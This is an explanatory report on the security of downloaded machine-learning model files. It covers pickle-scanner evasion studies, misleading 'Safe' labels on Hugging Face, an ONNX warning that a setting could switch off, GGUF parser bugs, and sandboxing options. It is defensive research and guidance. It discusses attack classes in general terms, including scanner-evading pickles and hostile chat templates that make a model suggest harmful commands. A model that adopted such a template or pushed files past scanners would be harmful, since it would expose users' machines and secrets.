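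False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose that one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches every malicious file but also flags a quarter of the harmless ones. It will flag about 251 of every 1,000 files, and only one of those will be an attack. People who see that many warnings soon learn to ignore them.

The value of a clean result is harder to quantify because it depends on the attacker. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran Picklescan and ModelScan on 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face, and each scanner caught 84. Neither scanner caught any of the 3,000 files that the team had built to evade them.

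The team also uploaded five representative files to public hubs. One class of file passed all five Hugging Face scanners that they checked. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for model files and flagged nothing. PyTorch's restricted reader stopped only 39 of 1,000 files in that class. However, the attack also requires tampering with the Python software on the victim's machine, so the pickle alone would not be enough.

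A clean scan is therefore decent evidence against a careless attacker who reuses a known trick. It is weak evidence against a careful one, who can download Picklescan and keep changing a file until it passes. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports doing much the same on Hugging Face, where the company uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository and no scanner detected it. Trail of Bits was promoting its own scanner, Fickling, at the time, but the other research supports its point. (Fickling avoids most such misses by flagging almost everything, as the table shows.)

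Several clean results are not much better than one if the scanners share the same blind spots. VirusTotal, for instance, has been adding support for Picklescan and ModelScan, so its result may partly repeat theirs. General antivirus engines add little protection against malicious pickles. When Pradhan's team looked up a publicly known malicious pickle that other researchers had made as a demonstration, only one of VirusTotal's 77 engines had detected it.

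Digregorio and colleagues cite a report that Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These are alerts, not confirmed attacks, and the harmless YOLO files suggest that many could be false alarms.

### What "safe" means for other formats

Hugging Face combines the results of its scanners by showing the most severe one. Digregorio's team tested this system with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the relevant CVEs became public. Each malicious file opened a command shell, which would let an attacker run any command.

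| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Keras file exploiting CVE-2025-1550 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Malicious Keras file with a Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras file with a Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two malicious Skops files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

In the first two rows, one company's scanner made up for the other's mistake. But a single false alarm also decides the label, as it did for the harmless Lambda layer. JFrog's scanner reported malicious code in a layer that did nothing, although Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says the scanner is designed to reduce false positives.

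The Skops result is the most worrying. No scanner understood the format, which Hugging Face itself had introduced in 2022, but Hugging Face still labeled the files "Safe". A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate and just as easy to display.

The same problem could affect GGUF, ONNX and safetensors files, where the main danger is often a malformed structure rather than suspicious code. Hugging Face's pages on its malware, pickle and third-party scans describe looking for malware or harmful code. They don't mention checking whether an array in a GGUF file fits inside the file, whether an ONNX graph gives an operation the inputs it needs, or whether the offsets in a safetensors header are valid.

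Some scanners may still make such checks. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI refers to "other exploits" beyond pickle and Keras, and scanners change often. But no published source supports assuming that a "safe" label includes these checks. The 96-byte GGUF file that crashes llama.cpp contains no code and no malware, so a search for either would find nothing.

A hub could easily add some of these checks. Comparing the stated size of each array with the size of the file would catch the 96-byte file and the type of file that made Ollama leak memory. It would miss many of the llama.cpp bugs, which depended on how one version of one program handled an unusual but consistent value. Only the runtime's developers can fix those bugs, and users need the update however the hub labeled the file.

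### The ONNX warning that a program could switch off

Warnings can also appear when a program downloads a model, and CVE-2026-28500 shows how one such warning failed. The `onnx` package's `onnx.hub.load()` function could fetch a model from the project's official collection or from another GitHub repository. If the repository was unofficial, the function warned that it was not trusted and stopped unless the user typed "y". Setting `silent=True` skipped both the warning and the question, as shown in the code reproduced by Corgea.

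As another safeguard, the function calculated a hash of the downloaded model and compared it with a published list. This could detect only a damaged download, because the list came from the same repository as the model, and a hostile publisher could list the hash of the hostile file.

Whether this was a vulnerability is debatable. A programmer had to name the unofficial repository and then turn the warning off, and the CVE rules generally exclude well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to a setting. There are also good reasons to have the option. For example, a laboratory server that fetches a new model every night would otherwise have to wait until morning for someone to type "y".

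However, `silent=True` also allowed ONNX to load models from untrusted sources, when the programmer may only have wanted fewer messages on the screen. ONNX could have suppressed the messages and still refused to load the model unless the programmer had separately approved the repository. `trust_remote_code` is a better name because a reviewer who sees it knows that someone has accepted a risk, whereas `silent` looks like a display setting.

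As with onnx-ir's empty `base_dir`, the harm may also fall on the user of a finished program, who can't see what its developer chose. NVD lists Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a platform on which companies build and run models, among the affected products. The listing doesn't show that the platform ever used the silent setting, but it does show that the `onnx` package is built into other software.

These are good reasons to change the function, and a CVE is defensible, but the severity scores are harder to defend. The official record gives 8.6, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-103* (2026) gives 9.1, which is "critical". Both scores are based on the assumption that an attack needs no action from anyone on the victim's side, although a programmer had to choose the repository and the setting.

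They also include harm that the flaw can't cause alone. According to the official record, stealing passwords and keys requires a second flaw that exposes files, such as ONNX's link bugs, which have their own CVEs and scores.

ONNX's maintainers removed the silent setting rather than defend it. When the CVE appeared in March 2026, it covered every version up to 1.20.1, and no fixed version existed. GCVE's *GHSA-hqmj-h5c6-369m* (2026) now describes the problem as "Resolved by removing the feature", but does not specify whether they removed only that setting or the whole download function. Better documentation would have satisfied the CVE rules on settings, but it would not have helped people using a program whose developer had already chosen the silent setting.

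## What these policies mean for people who download models

If a project's maintainers don't count crafted-model bugs as vulnerabilities, they may fix one without publishing an advisory or a CVE, or put off fixing it. Vulnerability scanners then have nothing to report, so a clean scan of a computer's software is weak evidence that the computer can safely open a stranger's model. For a pickle or a SavedModel, it is no evidence at all, because those files can do harm without exploiting a bug.

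Many bugs triggered by malicious model files do get CVEs. In *LIMA*, Sen, Longoria and Liu (2026) collected 60 published vulnerabilities in four programs that run language models locally. They attributed 25 to malicious model files, including 12 of the 15 in llama.cpp and 11 of the 15 in Ollama. The sample came from the US government's vulnerability database, so it leaves out bugs that maintainers fixed without disclosing them.

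Even when a flaw has a CVE, users may have no update to install. VPNCentral's *Hackers Can Abuse Ollama Model Uploads to Leak Sensitive Server Memory* describes CVE-2026-5757, which closely resembles the Ollama memory leak CVE-2026-7482. When CERT/CC published its warning on 22 April 2026, no patch was available. Ollama's security advisories page was empty, so an operator who relied on it would not have learned about the flaw.

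### A hobbyist with a community GGUF file

LM Studio is a free desktop program built on llama.cpp. According to TechSpot, users can download any compatible model from Hugging Face from within the program. Suppose a hobbyist uses it to try a storytelling model from an unknown publisher, on a laptop that also holds saved passwords and the login keys for a server at work.

If the file only crashes LM Studio, the attacker gains nothing. If it exploits a memory bug to run code, the attacker can reach whatever the hobbyist's account can reach, including the passwords and keys, and perhaps the work server too. A hostile chat template can't give the attacker this access by itself in llama.cpp, but it can make the model recommend a harmful command. The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found relied on tricks of this sort rather than memory bugs, so this is probably the more likely danger for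 now.

The engine falls under llama.cpp's policy. The project's maintainers tell people always to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and they count a model as untrusted if it uses "data obtained from unknown sources". Few publishers list all their training data, so this definition covers most famous models as well as the hobbyist's. The maintainers add that trust "is not binary" and that users should decide how careful to be. That is sensible, but the hobbyist can base the decision on little besides the publisher's name and a download count.

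The hobbyist installed LM Studio, not llama.cpp, so has probably never seen this policy. LM Studio's developers chose the engine and decide when its fixes reach their users, so they are largely responsible if a known parser bug causes the damage. llama.cpp's maintainers are responsible for fixing the bug, though they are volunteers and have promised little. The hobbyist suffers the loss in every case, and is responsible for running a command that a chatbot suggested.

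Tokarev and Itach point out that people often choose local models to keep confidential material away from outside companies. The computer that opens a stranger's model file therefore also holds that material, so a malicious file can cause a large loss.

### A company that converts models in its build system

Suppose a company makes a phone app that identifies plants. Its build system, the group of machines that automatically assemble and test its software, downloads ONNX and PyTorch models and converts them to a format that works on phones. The same system holds the key that the company uses to sign the app. An attacker who runs code there could steal the key, or could reach every customer by tampering with the app before the company signs it.

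For the ONNX models, the company can rely on the `onnx` package's promise of memory safety while it reads and checks them, but it is responsible for handling any model that uses up the machine's memory. The company may also want to run each model to confirm that the converted copy gives the same answers. If it does this in ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's advice to validate every model applies instead of the `onnx` promise.

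For the PyTorch models, PyTorch's maintainers are responsible if a file runs commands with `weights_only` on, and the company is responsible if it turned the setting off. Conversion usually also requires the model's Python code, because the converter has to work out which operations the model performs. `weights_only` doesn't protect the company from that code.

Companies that write conversion tools also leave most of this to the user. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, the guidance for its Model Optimizer library, warns that models, settings and data may all be malicious. It recommends loading signed files from trusted sources, giving the software as few permissions as possible, and limiting file sizes and running times. The limits are especially useful in a build system, where a conversion can hang overnight with nobody watching.

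The company can avoid the worst outcome by converting models on a separate machine that has no signing key and wiping that machine after each job. It should still treat the converted file as untrusted, because conversion may preserve a malformed value that harms the next program to read the file.

### A service that accepts customers' files

A hosting service lets customers upload models, runs them and sends back the results. The attacker is a customer, who can upload hundreds of files and see what happens to each. A successful attack could expose other customers' conversations, their private models or the service's own passwords. Crashes matter more than they do on a laptop, because one bad file can interrupt everybody's work.

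Runtime policies give this operator the least help. Most leave the user to handle resource exhaustion, and llama.cpp's policy makes the operator responsible for keeping customers' models apart. According to that policy, data can also leak between models that share a graphics card.

Updating one runtime doesn't necessarily help with another. Sen and colleagues built a GGUF file based on an old llama.cpp bug. Current llama.cpp handled it safely, but LocalAI, another program for running models, ran out of memory and stopped. LocalAI used a different GGUF parser, written in another language, that lacked llama.cpp's check. They also found two ways to crash Ollama 0.17.0 with impossible lengths in a GGUF file. Ollama is written mainly in Go, which stops a program before it can use such a length to write outside its memory. This prevents a takeover but still interrupts the service.

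The service is responsible for all of this. It can't argue that the victim chose to open an untrusted model, because the victim is another customer who never saw the file. At a minimum, it should run each customer's models in a separate process, so a crash affects only the customer who caused it. This would also have limited the damage from Ollama's memory leaks, because other customers' conversations would have been in a different process's memory.

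### Precautions in order of value

This order suits the hobbyist and, with some changes, the company. The hosting service should start with the sandbox, because attackers choose the files it loads.

| Precaution | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a numbers-only format, such as safetensors | Code that runs by design during loading | Bugs in the loader; Python files or templates that come with the weights |
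| 2. Use a restricted loading mode for anything else | Most hostile pickles | Flaws in the mode; resource exhaustion; the model's own Python code |
| 3. Update the runtime promptly | Bugs that the developers have fixed, with or without a CVE | Unknown bugs; anything the format allows |
| 4. Use a sandbox with no network access and no secrets | Most theft and damage, whatever the cause | Escapes from the sandbox; harmful advice that the user follows elsewhere |
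| 5. Pin the model's version and compare checksums | Later changes to the file | A file that was hostile from the start |

Choosing the format comes first because it takes almost no effort and removes the easiest attacks. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises publishers to share weights as safetensors, or as GGUF if they need to include other information. Downloaders should look for a publisher who has already done this, because converting a pickle file themselves means loading it first, which is the risky step.

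Updates matter even when no scanner has flagged a problem. People who use a desktop program have to update that program, because it usually includes its own copy of the engine. For example, installing the newest llama.cpp separately does not update the copy in LM Studio.

A sandbox limits more kinds of damage than anything else in the table, but it isn't the first step for everyone because it is harder than picking a different file. What the user lets the sandbox access matters more than which product they choose. If a container can read the hobbyist's home folder and connect to the internet, a malicious model can still steal the passwords.

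Pinning means asking for one exact version of a model instead of the latest. A checksum works like the hashes that Spark's maintainers recommend checking. A match proves that the file is unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the file's author is honest.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* describes three attacks that show what pinning and checksums can and can't do. If an attacker takes over a respected publisher's account and replaces a popular model, pinning protects people who had already chosen the earlier version. If an attacker alters a file during the download or in a computer's cache, a checksum from a reliable source would reveal the change. But if an attacker copies a popular model, adds something harmful and publishes the result under a new name, the checksum will match, because the victim has received exactly what the attacker published.

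Google acknowledges that digital signatures have the same limit, even when they come with a record of how the publisher built the file. Signatures and checksums are most useful to someone who already has a good reason to trust the publisher.

People should pin the model and keep updating the runtime. An old parser becomes more dangerous as researchers publish its bugs, but an old model file doesn't. If a model comes with Python code, they need to pin that code too.

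### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network on a computer. The program still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and enforces permissions, so it can escape the container by exploiting a kernel bug. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that containers running untrusted code are "a potential security risk to the host kernel", and recommends adding gVisor or small virtual machines.

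gVisor puts another program between the container and the kernel. When a model runtime asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request with its own code instead of just passing it on. It also blocks most kinds of request from itself to the real kernel, so an attacker who takes over gVisor still has few ways to reach a kernel bug.

A virtual machine goes further by running its own kernel on a simulated computer. Docker, whose software popularised containers, uses virtual machines for its AI agent sandboxes, which share no memory or processes with the host. The agent can still reach any folder that the user connects to the sandbox, including one that holds keys.

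Graphics cards weaken or complicate all of these. Large models run slowly without one, and the card's driver normally runs in the host's kernel. To use an NVIDIA card in a container, people install a toolkit that adds the card's devices and libraries as the container starts. The toolkit gives attackers another target, and Wiz, a security company, found a critical flaw in it, CVE-2024-0132, that allowed code to escape the container.

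gVisor keeps most of its protection when it gives a program access to a graphics card, but not against flaws in the card's driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that it passes approved requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host with very little change. If the driver mishandles one of those requests, a hostile program can exploit the bug from inside the sandbox. gVisor's developers describe the loss of speed as negligible, for the same reason: gVisor does little with each request. They tell users to keep the driver up to date with or without gVisor.

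gVisor supports only certain graphics cards and driver versions, and the driver version has to match exactly. Home cards such as the RTX 4090 will probably work, though gVisor doesn't officially support them. A cloud company can plan its machines around these restrictions more easily than a hobbyist can.

The usual way to give a virtual machine access to a graphics card is to hand over the whole card. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a system that runs each container in a small virtual machine. It attaches a special driver to every graphics card in the host, which reserves the cards for virtual machines. This suits a service with dedicated servers but is awkward on a laptop with a single card, where the user will often have to choose between running a model fast and isolating it well.

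Some steps don't need the graphics card, however. The plant app company can usually convert its models on an ordinary processor, so it can do this in a virtual machine with no graphics card and lose little. A hosting service could check uploaded files the same way before loading them on expensive hardware. This would limit the damage from bugs in the parser, but not from bugs that appear only when the model starts to compute, like the out-of-bounds read on the graphics processor that Keys described.

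### Is "use a sandbox" realistic advice?

Advice to run models in a sandbox is very common. After Tokarev and Itach published flaws in llama.cpp, eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* told organisations to use containers, virtual machines or other isolation "where appropriate". Someone who already runs servers can do that, but a person who has just installed a chat program would have to work out which kind of sandbox they need, how to give it access to a graphics card, and how to move a 20-gigabyte model into it.

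There is little direct evidence of how many people do this. Sen and colleagues write that proposals for sandboxing such programs "remain largely unevaluated in practice". The evidence on easier precautions, such as updating, isn't encouraging. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9 fixed the first safe-mode flaw, 2.x versions from 2023 were still downloaded far more than most 3.x versions. They caution that this isn't rigorous proof. Automated systems may account for many of the downloads, but those systems also load models.

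Even people who publish models don't consistently pin versions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* used Bandit, a tool that looks for risky Python, to scan custom model code from Hugging Face. The most common medium-severity warning, with 3,803 cases, was for unsafe downloads from the hub, which generally means that the code doesn't request a fixed version.

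The same researchers found that some developers complained they couldn't deploy a model because of a hosting platform's sandbox or its limits on custom code. Others, to stay safe, copied a repository and edited its files so that they wouldn't have to turn on `trust_remote_code`. People who do this have to maintain their own copy from then on.

Few people are likely to build a sandbox themselves, so the default settings of desktop programs matter a great deal. Docker Model Runner and llamafile both have documented isolation. Docker Model Runner uses llama.cpp by default, and llamafile is a version of llama.cpp that can pack the engine and a model into a single file. The table shows what each program does without extra settings, according to Docker and to Mozilla.ai, which publishes llamafile's documentation.

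| Program | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Model Runner | Container | Apple's `sandbox-exec` | Job Objects |
| llamafile as a server, without a graphics card | Blocks outgoing connections, changes to files and new programs | None | None |
| llamafile in its normal chat mode, or with a graphics card | None | None | None |

Docker's approach has improved since its first test version for Macs, which Docker said ran the engine directly on the host to get the speed of the graphics processor. The Windows protection may still be much weaker than the others. Job Objects group a program's processes and limit the resources they use, but they don't by themselves stop a program from reading the user's files. Docker also warns that anything able to reach Model Runner's interface can, without a password, tell it to download and load a model. Another program on the same network might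 therefore choose the file.

llamafile's sandbox is well designed for the case it covers. If a crafted model takes over the server, the attacker can read the user's files but can't open a connection to send them anywhere. An extra option, `--confine-reads`, hides most of the files as well. However, a hobbyist with a Windows laptop or a Mac gets no sandbox, and neither does someone on Linux who starts llamafile in the normal way. The user can get one on Linux by running only the server and turning off the graphics card, which makes most models much slower.

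Mozilla.ai also points out that llamafile imposes these limits on itself, so a stranger who distributes a llamafile could have removed them. Opening a stranger's llamafile means running that stranger's program, and only a sandbox set up outside the llamafile will help.

The default behavior of LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All is harder to establish. Unless their developers document a sandbox, users should assume that a model file opens with all the permissions of their own account.

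Software developers can do this work for users, as browser developers have shown. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires developers to sandbox any model that processes complex data from an untrustworthy source, such as a picture from a website. If websites can supply their own models, a trusted part of the browser must control which operations those models can reach. Models that Google delivers through a verified channel get the same trust as the rest of Chrome's code. Chrome's developers have far more money and staff than llama.cpp's volunteers, but the makers of desktop programs could adopt part of this approach by reading model files in a separate process with no access to the network or the user's documents.

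Until they do, a hobbyist's best options are modest. A second account on the laptop, without administrator rights or saved passwords, keeps many of the main account's secrets out of reach and normally still allows use of the graphics card. Someone who only wants to try a model they don't trust can open it on a rented machine or in a Kaggle notebook, which runs in isolation on Kaggle's computers. The file can then attack only what the user has put there. However, the user's prompts also leave the laptop, which many people run models at home to avoid.
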